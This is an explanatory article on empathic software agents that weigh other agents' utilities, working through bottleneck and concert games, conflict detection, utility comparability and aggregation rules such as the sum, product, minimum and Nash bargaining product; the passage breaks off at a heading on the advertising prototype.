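# Empathic agents: how an agent can weigh other agents' utilities when it chooses how to act

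## What an empathic agent is

An empathic agent is a software agent that takes other agents' interests into account when it decides how to act. An agent here is any system that selects its own actions, such as the control software of a vehicle, a recommender system or a personal assistant. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) gave the term this sense in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*. Their agent considers the utility function of every agent it could affect. An agent's utility function gives a number to each combination of all agents' actions, with higher numbers for outcomes that agent prefers. The empathic agent pursues its own best outcome if the others can accept it, and otherwise looks for one that serves the whole group.

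In the first example, two vehicles, A and B, arrive at a bottleneck too narrow for both. Each can drive or wait. If A considers only its own utility, it may drive because it expects B to stop rather than crash. B can reason the same way about A. If A also considers B's utility, it should wait, because B is the faster vehicle. A loses little by letting B through, while B would lose more by being stuck behind A.

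### Two example games

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for cases like this. A joint action is one action for each agent, taken together (Kampik and colleagues write "action tuple"). The bottleneck has four of them, and a payoff table shows what each is worth. B needs 10 time units to pass and A needs 20, so A waits 10 units if B goes first and B waits 20 if A does. An agent that does not wait at all gets a utility of 1, and each unit of waiting takes off 0.01. If both wait, neither ever gets through, and both get 0. A crash is worth minus infinity. A's utility stands first in each cell:

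| | B drives | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives** | −∞, −∞ | 1, 0.8 |
| **A waits** | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A's best joint action is the one in which A drives and B waits. A cannot bring it about alone, because B decides whether to wait. A's utility function does not depend on how long B waits, because the 0.9 reflects only A's own delay. A considers B's utilities alongside its own only when it chooses how to act.

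A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. At the bottleneck, there are two such equilibria, each with one agent driving and the other waiting. If A drives and B waits, A's utility would fall from 1 to 0 if it switched to waiting, and the two would crash if B switched to driving. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped. The concept therefore rules out the crash and the standoff, but it doesn't determine who goes first. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, interpret the two equilibria of a similar game as conventions about who yields to whom, and suggest that a visible difference between the players, such as age, could favour one convention. They also stress that the concept identifies stable outcomes without specifying how the players reach them.

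That similar game is "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to meet at a concert but favour different composers. Kampik and colleagues extended an earlier textbook version of it for their second example, adding Mozart and less tidy tastes. A wants company for Bach and Mozart but enjoys Stravinsky almost as much alone. B likes company too, except at Bach, where B has to listen to A's opinions about the music. Rows are A's choices and columns are B's:

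| | B: Bach | B: Stravinsky | B: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Bach** | 6, 1.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A: Stravinsky** | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A: Mozart** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both Nash equilibria. Going to Mozart together, which B likes best, is not, because A would get 3 there but could get 4 by going to Stravinsky alone. In the full example, the Stravinsky venue has banned A. The ban is an acceptability rule, which forbids a joint action regardless of its utility. Under the ban, going to Mozart together becomes an equilibrium, and the remaining options are Bach together (6, 1.1) and Mozart together (3, 4).

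The concert is a harder choice than the bottleneck. At the bottleneck, the vehicle that goes first gets a utility of 1, and yielding lowers A's utility by 0.1 and B's by 0.2, so almost any way of taking both vehicles into account favours letting B go first. At the concert, moving from Bach to Mozart lowers A's utility by 3 and raises B's by 2.9. Looking at both utility functions isn't enough to settle that choice, because someone also has to decide how to combine them.

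### Conflicts of interests

Kampik and colleagues define a conflict of interests as a situation in which no joint action is best for every agent at once. To test for one, collect the joint actions that give A its highest utility, written $\arg\max u_A$, do the same for B, and see whether the two sets share a member. A conflict exists exactly when they do not:

$$\arg\max u_A \cap \arg\max u_B = \varnothing$$

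Both examples contain a conflict. At the bottleneck, A's set contains only "A drives, B waits" and B's set contains only "B drives, A waits". At the concert, A's set contains only "both go to Bach" and B's set contains only "both go to Mozart". With more than two agents, there is a conflict unless at least one member belongs to all the sets.

The preprint of *Empathic Autonomous Agents* has a misprint in its conflict-detection function, which returns "true" when the sets overlap, contradicting the definition in the sentence above it. Coded literally, the function would report a conflict when everyone wants the same thing and report none at the bottleneck. *Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2018), a companion paper on agents that argue about their rules, gives the correct test, most clearly in its prose: a conflict exists if none of an agent's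 own best options matches a best option of all the others.

A later summary, *Empathic Agents* (Kampik, 2019), defines a conflict differently, as the absence of an acceptable equilibrium that maximises every agent's utility. The word "equilibrium" adds nothing, since an agent that already has its highest possible utility cannot gain by changing its action. The word "acceptable" does matter, because two agents may want the same unacceptable outcome.

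Agents can get a bad result even when there is no conflict. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two people who want to meet at one of three stadium gates and do not care which. All three meetings are best for both, so there is no conflict, but they can still go to different gates. The test for conflict also compares only each agent's favourites, not how strongly the agent prefers them, so the bottleneck would count as a conflict even if waiting lowered each vehicle's utility by only a thousandth of a unit. Kampik and colleagues grant that the bare definition includes many situations that most societies would not regard as conflicts, and they add acceptability rules partly for that reason.

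### In what sense the agent is empathic

Kampik and colleagues define empathy following the philosopher Amy Coplan, in a sense unrelated to software that recognises or displays feelings. In *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011), Coplan argued that researchers had stretched the term to cover everything from mimicry to high-level perspective-taking. She proposed limiting it to a "complex, imaginative process" in which the observer simulates what is going on in another person's mind, given that person's situation, while keeping the other's states distinct from their own. This excludes emotional contagion, where one person catches another's mood, and "pseudo-empathy", Coplan's term for a self-oriented kind of perspective-taking. Vehicle A would be doing something like pseudo-empathy if it estimated B's loss from waiting with its own figures instead of B's.

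Kampik and colleagues leave out the words "complex" and "imaginative" when they quote Coplan's definition of empathy. In *Empathy*, Coplan (2011) uses "complex" to mean both cognitive and affective, and "imaginative" to mean representing states that the observer cannot perceive directly. The empathic agent has no affective side, and in its original form it does not need imagination because it has access to the other agent's utility function. It still fits the rest of the definition, which is simulating another's point of view while keeping it separate from one's own. Kampik and colleagues say that they wanted a "rationality-oriented" definition to avoid the technical ambiguity of emotional ones. That is a sensible choice for an engineer, but it leaves the agent with less than Coplan meant by empathy.

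Like an empathic agent, a competent selfish agent may know the other agent's utility function, but it uses this knowledge only to predict what the other will do. At the bottleneck, selfish A drives because it knows that B hates crashing and expects B to wait. An empathic A has the same knowledge, but can also treat B's losses as a reason to let B go first.

A team member with only a common goal differs from an empathic agent in the opposite way, because it has no interests of its own to give up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents fail, counts a setting as common-interest only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents meet this condition if they win or lose a prize as a team, but not if each wants the prize for itself. An empathic agent keeps its own utility function and first tries the option it prefers, so Kampik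 and colleagues place their agents on the border between "mixed-motive" games, in which interests partly overlap, and fully cooperative ones.

The bottleneck example is close to fully cooperative. *Multi-Agent Risks* uses two autonomous vehicles on one road as an example of agents with nearly identical goals, because a collision would hurt both far more than getting slightly ahead could help either. Similarly, in the payoff table, the agents compete over payoffs of 0.1 and 0.2, while a collision would be infinitely bad for both. The concert example is therefore a better test of whether an agent will give something up for another.

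Some agents model others in order to persuade them. In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (2011), Black and Atkinson designed a dialogue system in which two agents exchange arguments until they agree on an action. The speaker keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely each value (a social interest that an argument can appeal to) is to decide the matter for the listener. It then picks an argument that appeals to a value it thinks the listener ranks highly. Kampik and colleagues object that this agent does not compromise and only uses its model to persuade more effectively.

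The objection seems right but a little harsh. Black and Atkinson assume that their agents do not mislead each other, and a dialogue succeeds only if both agree to an action that each finds acceptable. Still, the speaker argues only for actions that suit its own preferences, and it uses what it knows about the listener to decide how to argue for them. An empathic agent's knowledge of others can also change which action it wants.

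### Origin and intended uses

The idea came from Umeå University in Sweden, where Kampik was a doctoral student supervised by Nieves and Lindgren. In a news item for the university, Mikael Hansson describes Kampik's project as part of a wider effort to build socially intelligent software that collaborates with people. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren presented the concept at a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems in Stockholm in July 2018, and *Empathic Autonomous Agents* appeared in the workshop's proceedings the following year. The paper contains three decision procedures, "naive", "lazy" and "full", which differ in how many joint actions the agent considers.

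Kampik singled out recommender systems as a promising use of empathic agents. Such systems typically optimise for clicks and views, which stand in for the provider's interests and largely fail to reflect the effect on the user. In the companion paper's prototype, one agent selects advertisements for a provider, and another represents the user and can end the session. Showing a vodka advertisement is worth 3 to the provider and −100 to the user, while a university advertisement is worth 1 to the provider and 10 to the user, so a provider's agent that considers only revenue shows the vodka advertisement.

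Kampik and colleagues suggested other applications. Empathic vehicles could settle situations that fixed traffic rules do not cover. In multi-agent manufacturing systems, empathic agents might spend less time negotiating. Health applications that try to change people's behaviour could balance the burden on the healthcare system against a patient's freedom to make unhealthy choices. Kampik and colleagues said that their prototypes illustrate the concept and do not solve any practical problem.

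### The original assumptions

The proposal rests on three explicit simplifications. One is that all agents act once, at the same time, each choosing from a finite list of actions. No agent can therefore wait to see what another does or repay a favour later.

Another assumption is that every agent knows every utility function. Kampik and colleagues call a fully observable world unrealistic for practical use, and they suggest that an agent might learn others' utility functions by watching their behavior. In the advertising prototype, the agents send each other their utility values.

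Finally, Kampik and colleagues assume that all the agents are empathic and built in the same way. They defend this assumption for closed environments, where one designer controls every agent, and leave malevolent agents and agents of other designs for later work.

Public roads are not closed in that way. In October 2026, bystanders in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, stuck facing each other on a narrow street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, remarks that developers had trained such cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but the cars now also meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), adds that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed and advanced several times without clearing the way, and that the companies' cars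 cannot negotiate with each other. The video shows the bottleneck without two of the assumptions, but it does not test empathic agents, because it does not show what any of the cars was computing.

A shared design may not be enough either. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two Waymos touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street and blocked a third. Waymo said it was looking into the cause, which could have been a simple driving error.

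*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence about agents that serve different users. The study gave language-model agents tasks from different users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared each team with a single agent serving everyone. The teams did worse in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, where each agent started out knowing only its own user's needs, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value even though they could message each other, while the single agent reached 64%. Conflicting interests were only part of the problem, since many agents in the larger teams never acted.

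One of the four settings is close to a bottleneck. Four users each want a software fix merged before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all four. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the value of the best feasible plan, against 92% for the single agent, and seldom merged the fixes in order of value. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority, and had an extra agent lead the team and cut the last fix, the teams achieved 97%. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without a leader. The teams had fallen short in large part because they lacked a common measure of whose request mattered more, though these were not empathic agents in Kampik's sense and the ranking came from outside.

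## Comparing and combining utilities

At the concert, moving to Mozart lowers A's utility by 3 and raises B's by 2.9. This is a near tie only if one unit of A's utility is worth as much as one unit of B's, and neither agent's preferences determine whether it is. An empathic agent therefore needs two things that the utility functions do not supply: a way to make the agents' utilities comparable, and an aggregation function, which is a formula that combines those utilities into one number, the shared utility of a joint action.

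### Why the numbers are not comparable as they stand

The usual way to attach numbers to preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1947 they proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises. The function's numbers describe which gambles the agent would accept. B's utility is 4 for Mozart with A, 2 for Stravinsky with A and 1 for any concert alone. B should therefore be indifferent between Stravinsky with A for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of Mozart with A and a two-thirds chance of a concert alone, because the gamble's expected utility is also 2 (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1).

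Now multiply B's numbers by 10, giving 40, 20 and 10. The gamble is still worth exactly as much as Stravinsky. Add 10 to the original numbers instead, giving 14, 12 and 11, and the same holds. In general, if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does

$$u' = a\,u + b \qquad \text{for any } a > 0 \text{ and any } b.$$

B's choices can show that the step from Stravinsky to Mozart is twice as large for B as the step from solitude to Stravinsky, but not how either step compares with one of A's. B's gain of 2.9 from switching to Mozart could just as well be 29 or 0.29 if all of B's utilities were rescaled to match.

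The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between comparing levels of utility (is A better off than B?) and comparing differences (does A gain more than B loses?). As he explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), adding up utilities requires comparable differences but not comparable levels, whereas looking after the worst-off agent requires the reverse.

### A shared system of values

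Kampik and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that agents can resolve a conflict of interests only if they share a system of values. They split each utility function into two steps. A mapping specific to agent $i$, written $a2c_i$, takes a joint action to its consequences for that agent. A second mapping, $uq$, takes consequences to numbers and is the same for everyone:

$$u_i(\text{joint action}) = uq\big(a2c_i(\text{joint action})\big)$$

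Two agents can then get different utilities from one joint action only if its consequences for them differ.

This works smoothly at the bottleneck. If A waits and B drives, the consequence for A is a wait of 10 units and the consequence for B is no wait. The shared mapping takes off the same amount per unit for both vehicles, which gives 0.9 and 1. (The preprint lists a wait of 20 as worth 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B, which would break its own rule. But A never waits 20 units in this game, so the entry is almost certainly a misprint for 10.)

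However, the shared mapping rests on the judgement that a unit of waiting is equally bad for both vehicles. Suppose B is taking a patient to hospital and A is carrying gravel. The designer can list "patient waits 20 units" as a separate consequence with its own number, but must then decide how much delay to gravel is as bad as a given delay to a patient, and the two-step structure doesn't help with that decision.

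For the concert, Kampik and colleagues assign utilities directly, without specifying consequences, partly for brevity and partly because the numbers reflect subjective taste. But subjective taste is where a shared mapping from consequences to utilities would be most needed. If consequences are things that anybody could observe, such as "hears Stravinsky alone", the mapping must give A and B the same number, even though hearing Stravinsky alone is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. If consequences include the experience itself, such as "greatly enjoys Stravinsky alone", the numbers can differ, but whoever wrote "greatly" has already compared A's enjoyment with B's.

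Harsanyi's own proposal puts the difference in the person. He writes agent $i$'s utility in position $A_i$ as

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where $R_i$ lists the psychological characteristics that explain $i$'s tastes and $V$ is the same for everyone. This is close to the shared mapping, with the agent's own traits counted among the consequences. Harsanyi concedes that people know very little about $V$ and have to rely on their own imperfect estimates of it, which will go wrong most often for people from very different backgrounds. He argues that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. For ordinary goods and misfortunes he thinks the difficulty exaggerated, but for cultural tastes he allows that it may be insurmountable: an outsider may have no way to tell whether admirers of some esoteric art really enjoy it or deceive themselves. By that standard the bottleneck is an easy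 case and the concert is a hard one.

In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin discusses a similar idea from political philosophy, John Rawls's proposal to measure people's welfare by their share of basic goods such as food, health and education. Moulin writes that a common index of these goods "pushes the difficulty back without eliminating it", because it imposes the same trade-offs on people who would make different ones. The same criticism applies to the shared value system, which assumes that someone has already solved the problem of comparison. The system may still be adequate in the closed environments for which Kampik and colleagues designed their agents, because a factory owner, for example, can decree that a minute's delay counts the same at every machine.

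Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call a set of utility functions comparable if they have a common unit, meaning a change to the outcome, described without reference to anyone's preferences, that raises every agent's utility by the same amount. If each person's utility rises by 1 with each extra dollar, dollars are such a unit. Saved waiting time could be one at the bottleneck. Some sets of preferences have no common unit, while others have several, which generally lead to different rankings for the group. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among them takes further economic or ethical considerations, so the theory still needs an outside judgement, but only to choose the unit.

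### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose the agents accept the numbers as given. Three aggregation functions dominate the literature: the sum of the utilities, their product and their minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off agent. In the concert game they give:

| | Utilities (A, B) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | 6, 1.1 | **7.1** | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| **Both go to Stravinsky** | 5, 2 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
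| **Both go to Mozart** | 3, 4 | 7 | **12** | **3** |

Going separately scores lower than any of these on all three measures. Bach therefore has the highest sum, while Mozart has the highest product and the highest minimum. A's ban from the Stravinsky venue doesn't change these results. At the bottleneck, letting B go first scores highest on all three measures.

Kampik and colleagues' definition does not specify a function for combining the agents' utilities, but their examples use the product to introduce "some notion of fairness". Kampik later called the sum the most intuitive choice and repeated that the product can give a fairer distribution. The product is fairer in the sense that, for a fixed total, it is largest when the shares are equal. If two agents divide a total of 7, the product is 10 for shares of 5 and 2, 12 for shares of 3 and 4, and 12.25 for equal shares.

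The three formulas belong to one family. For $n$ agents with positive utilities, and a number $p$ that the designer sets,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{u_1^p + u_2^p + \dots + u_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this formula is the average, which ranks joint actions as the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026), a study of fairness in learning algorithms, describes a smaller $p$ as "stronger aversion to unequal utility profiles". Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or constant-elasticity formula for short. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022), Wei, Ogura and colleagues built a weighted version into learning agents. The formula ignores inequality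 when the exponent is 1, which makes it a plain weighted sum, and not when the exponent is 0, as they say.

In the concert game, Bach has the highest score at $p = 1$, but Mozart scores higher at every $p$ below about 0.94. Even a slight aversion to inequality therefore makes both agents choose Mozart.

The family is less arbitrary than it looks, because Moulin derives it from a few requirements:

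- If an agent is equally well off under two options, its utility should not affect the choice between them. For a continuous ranking, this means that the score must be a sum $\sum_i g(u_i)$ for some increasing function $g$.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive factor should not change the ranking. This leaves only powers and the logarithm as candidates for $g$.
- Moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged and the gap reduced, should never lower the score. This rules out every $p$ above 1.

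This leaves the family with $p$ at most 1. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the family approaches leximin, a refined version of the minimum that compares the second-worst-off agents if the worst-off are tied, and so on. In the concert game, the utilities are 4 and 1 if A goes to Stravinsky alone, and 1 and 1 if A goes to Bach alone. The minimum is 1 in both cases, but leximin ranks going to Stravinsky higher. Moulin's requirements leave the designer with a single number to choose, $p$.

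His example of a shared radio illustrates that number. Suppose ten people work in one room, where six like one station, three like another and one likes a third. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite station and 0 from the others, and a manager divides the time between the stations. Maximising the sum means playing the majority's station all day. Maximising the minimum gives each station a third of the time, however many fans it has. Maximising the product gives the stations 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, in proportion to their number of fans.

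Moulin finds the proportional answer sensible for musical taste, but he favors other answers in other situations. If the groups are in sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, he finds it compelling to save the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum of utilities. If each station carries news from a different home town, he finds equal time sensible because the utilities then measure a need. A designer of empathic agents would likewise have to decide which rule suits each application, and a single rule may not suit a vehicle that meets both commuters and ambulances.

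The sum and the product of utilities can also favour different groups of trained agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares several kinds of learning agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if the group keeps a river clean. Selecting agents by their total return gave a group that harvested 1,405 apples and scored 65 on a product-based measure. Selecting them by that measure gave a group that harvested 1,353 apples and scored 270, so the harvest was about 4% smaller but divided far more evenly. The product did worse in a second game, Commons Harvest, where the settings it favoured made agents equal by lowering production to the level of ordinary learners. The study therefore reports both measures, along with the return of the poorest agent.

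### Changes of scale and of zero

Since an agent's preferences do not fix the scale or the zero of its utility function, it matters what happens to each formula when these change. Here is what the three pick in the concert game after a change to B's numbers alone:

| B's numbers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As given** | Bach | Mozart | Mozart |
| **Multiplied by 10** | Mozart | Mozart | Bach |
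| **Increased by 10** | Bach | Bach | Bach |

Multiplying B's utilities by 10 gives Mozart the highest sum, with 43 against 25 for Stravinsky and 17 for Bach. Mozart also keeps the highest product, because every product grows by the same factor. Adding 10 to B's utilities instead raises every sum by 10, so Bach keeps the highest sum, but the highest product moves from Mozart to Bach, with 66.6 against 60 for Stravinsky and 42 for Mozart. This is because switching from Bach to Mozart now raises B's utility only from 11.1 to 14, a proportionally small gain that is outweighed by A's loss of half its utility.

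In both cases, the choice that maximizes the minimum utility changes to Bach, because the larger numbers make B look well off and A look worse off. Applying the same increasing transformation to every agent's utilities does not affect this choice, which depends only on who is worse off than whom. It can affect the choice that maximizes the sum. For example, replacing every utility with its square root changes that choice from Bach to Mozart.

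Moulin reports that, among the ways of scoring a group's utilities that he considers, only the sum is independent of each agent's zero, and only the product is independent of each agent's scale. This matters when agents report their own utilities, because an agent can gain under the sum by exaggerating its scale and under the minimum by understating it.

This also applies to the design of Kampik and colleagues. They introduce a shared value system to make utilities comparable, but then multiply the utilities. The system's units don't affect which joint action has the highest product; only its zeros do. Their claim that agents need comparable utilities to resolve a conflict is therefore too strong, since agreed zeros are enough for the product. But they don't justify the zeros in their concert example, so it is unclear why an evening alone is worth 1 to B rather than 0 or 11.

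### Negative numbers and fallbacks

Multiplying utilities has a worse problem with zero, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In the advertising prototype, the vodka advertisement has a product of 3 × (−100) = −300, so it ranks below the university advertisement, whose product is 1 × 10 = 10. If the vodka advertisement also damaged the provider's reputation, making the utilities −3 and −100, its product would be 300 and it would rank first despite harming both parties.

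A crash at the bottleneck has a utility of minus infinity for each of the two vehicles, so the product of their utilities is plus infinity, the highest possible score. Kampik and colleagues have a rule that forbids the crash, so their example is safe, but an agent that only maximized the product would choose to crash. Replacing minus infinity with a large finite loss would not help, because a utility of −1,000 for each vehicle gives a product of one million.

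Wei and colleagues had the same problem with negative rewards in the constant-elasticity formula. They apply the formula to gains and losses separately and subtract the second result from the first. This prevents two losses from turning into a gain, but it reverses the effect of inequality on the score for losses. With equal weights and an exponent of 0.5, a loss of 50 for each of two agents scores −50, while a loss of 100 for one and nothing for the other scores −25. A designer who chose that exponent to spread gains evenly would also be encouraging the agents to concentrate losses on one agent.

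An older repair is to measure each agent's gain from a fallback, which is what the agent gets if there is no agreement. John Nash proposed the resulting formula in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. With $d_i$ for agent $i$'s fallback, the Nash bargaining product is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i), \qquad \text{with } u_i \ge d_i \text{ for every agent.}$$

It has almost nothing to do with the Nash equilibrium apart from the name, as *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out. The condition on the right is necessary because two losses would otherwise multiply to a gain again. If showing no advertisement is worth 0 to both parties, the condition excludes the harmful vodka advertisement, and the university advertisement is chosen.

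In the concert game, A can guarantee itself 4 by going to Stravinsky, and B can guarantee itself 1. Compared with these fallbacks, Bach gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 0.1, a product of 0.2. Stravinsky gives each a gain of 1, a product of 1. Mozart is ruled out because it would leave A with 3, below its fallback. The Nash bargaining product is therefore highest for Stravinsky, which none of the simpler formulas chose.

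This choice does not depend on how anyone scales or shifts the utilities, so it does not require comparing A's utilities with B's. If B's numbers all rise by 10, so does B's fallback, and the gains stay the same. If B's numbers are ten times as large, every product is ten times as large, so their ranking does not change.

The drawback is that the outcome now depends on what each agent could get without the other. A benefits from this because it enjoys Stravinsky alone. Once A's ban from the venue applies, A can be sure of only 1. The products become 0.5 for Bach and 6 for Mozart, so the agents go to Mozart. B's tastes are the same in both cases, but B gets 4 instead of 2 because A's alternative got worse. That is reasonable between bargainers, who would reject anything worse than their fallback. But it is odd for an agent meant to care about others to give someone less because their alternatives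 are poor.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, the theorem has three premises about rankings of gambles (a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result):

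1. The ranking for the group as a whole obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the consistency conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down.
2. The ranking for each individual obeys them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

It follows that the group's ranking is given by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. Roughly, the third premise makes the group's ranking depend only on the individuals' expected utilities, and the first makes that dependence linear. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers gave correct ones.

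Suppose the concert game allows a gamble with a two-thirds chance that both go to Bach and a one-third chance that both go to Mozart. The gamble gives A an expected utility of 5, the same as going to Stravinsky together, and gives B about 2.07 instead of 2. By the third premise, the group must rank the gamble above Stravinsky. Stravinsky therefore never maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights in this game, although it does maximize the Nash bargaining product when gambles are not available.

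A product of expected utilities satisfies the third premise but breaks the first. In this game, the product is highest for a gamble with about an 81% chance of Mozart and a 19% chance of Bach, where it is 12.3, compared with 12 for Mozart and 6.6 for Bach. An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a gamble above both of its possible results. The disagreement depends partly on whether a group may do so. Someone who thinks it fair to give A at least a chance of Bach will doubt the first premise, and Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether the axioms are suitable for judging what is best overall.

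For empathic agents, the most serious objection to Harsanyi's theorem is that it leaves the weights open. In the concert game, Bach wins with equal weights, but Mozart wins if B's weight is about 3.5% larger than A's. Greaves otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts that he established at most a weighted sum. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), no version of the theorem could guarantee equal weights without giving the scale of each utility function a meaning of its own. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities, but an agent still has to compare them to choose the weights.

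The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities describing attitudes to gambles need not measure how well off someone is. A cautious person may enjoy the best concert as much as a bold person does and still refuse the gamble. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could reasonably give it one. If she is right, the dispute is largely about words. Either way, it matters less to an engineer than the missing weights do, because the engineer can choose what the numbers stand for.

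### Kaneko and Nakamura's argument for the product

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) assume an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst possible for every individual. They set out several criteria that a reasonable social ranking of outcomes should satisfy, and prove that only the product of everyone's gains over the origin satisfies them all. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this leaves no weights to choose. Rescaling or shifting an individual's utilities doesn't affect the ranking either, because the origin's utility changes with them.

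The main objection is that the ranking depends on which outcome serves as the origin. In the concert game, an obvious choice is an evening on which the agents go separately and A is not at Stravinsky, which is worth 1 to each agent. With that origin, Mozart wins with a product of 6. But suppose the designer adds a fire at the concert hall as a possible outcome, with a utility of −60 for both agents. The fire is now the worst outcome for both, so it becomes the origin. Bach then scores 66 × 61.1 = 4,032.6 and Mozart scores 63 × 64 = 4,032, so the agents go to Bach.

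Nobody would ever choose the fire, yet listing it changes the decision. The reason is that if everyone's utility rises by a large constant $c$, the product for two agents is

$$(u_A + c)(u_B + c) = c^2 + c\,(u_A + u_B) + u_A u_B,$$

and the middle term, which contains the sum, swamps the last one. The further away the worst outcome lies, the more the product behaves like the sum, and the less it protects the agent with the smaller share. Vehicles are a natural case for concern, since a crash is a far worse outcome than any delay.

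Caradonna and Raines show that, for preferences over gambles, the weighted sum and the product both add up comparable utilities, but in different units. For the sum, a unit is a fixed shift of probability from worse results to better ones. For the product, a unit is a proportional increase in the chance of escaping the worst result. This increase multiplies every agent's gain over that result by the same factor, so it raises the logarithm of each gain by the same amount. If the preferences are varied enough, these two kinds of unit and their mixtures are the only ones possible. A designer who picks the product over the sum therefore still compares the agents, but by proportional gains instead of absolute ones.

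## Rules about which actions are acceptable

If an empathic agent only maximised shared utility, it would have to make any sacrifice that raised the total. Suppose the two concert-goers add their utilities, and that going to Mozart with A is worth 40 to B instead of 4. A would then have to go along even if it hated Mozart and valued the evening at −25, because the total of 15 is still higher than the 7.1 from Bach. Kampik and colleagues add acceptability rules partly to prevent this, so their framework does not judge actions only by their consequences.

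### Striking out a joint action

Each agent $j$ has an acceptability function $acc_j$, which takes a joint action and returns true or false. (It returns "null" for impossible combinations, such as A attending two concerts at once.) A joint action is acceptable only if every agent's function returns true. The agents then revise their utility functions:

$$u'_i(\text{joint action}) = \begin{cases} u_i(\text{joint action}) & \text{if } acc_j(\text{joint action}) = \text{true for every agent } j,\\ \text{null} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

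Null is a blank, so an agent cannot choose that joint action however much anyone would gain from it. At the concert, the rule that bans A from the Stravinsky venue returns false whenever A goes there, with or without B, and this removes a whole row of the table:

| | B: Bach | B: Stravinsky | B: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Bach** | 6, 1.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A: Stravinsky** | null | null | null |
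| **A: Mozart** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

B may still go to Stravinsky, but only alone. The preprint's revised utility functions blank out the wrong cells, those in which B goes to Stravinsky. This error matters because going to Mozart together is an equilibrium only if A cannot go to Stravinsky alone.

A designer could instead express the ban as a large penalty, but a large enough gain for B would then outweigh it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on training agents to follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) criticises an earlier framework of their own for this reason. The framework turned moral judgements into rewards that the agent could trade against success at its task, which is a poor fit for norms that people treat as obligations.

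Kampik and colleagues suggest minus infinity as an alternative to null, so that agents can tell forbidden joint actions from impossible ones. If the aggregation function is the product, this would rank the forbidden action first, and it would do the same with the crash at the bottleneck.

The rules can also forbid too much. If they forbid every joint action, the agents have nothing left to choose, and Kampik and colleagues note that their method assumes at least one acceptable option. A single agent's function can forbid a joint action for everybody, so B could secure its favourite evening by declaring everything except Mozart unacceptable. The only safeguard against this is the assumption that all agents derive their functions from the same system of values.

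Kampik and colleagues use these rules to give a second, "pragmatic" definition of a conflict of interests. An agent faces a conflict if none of the joint actions that are best for it is acceptable to everyone. By this definition, the concert example contains no conflict, even with the ban, because the rules allow A and B to go to Bach together or to Mozart together. But A and B still want different things, and a rule that only removes a few outcomes doesn't settle which of them should give way.

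### The advertising prototype

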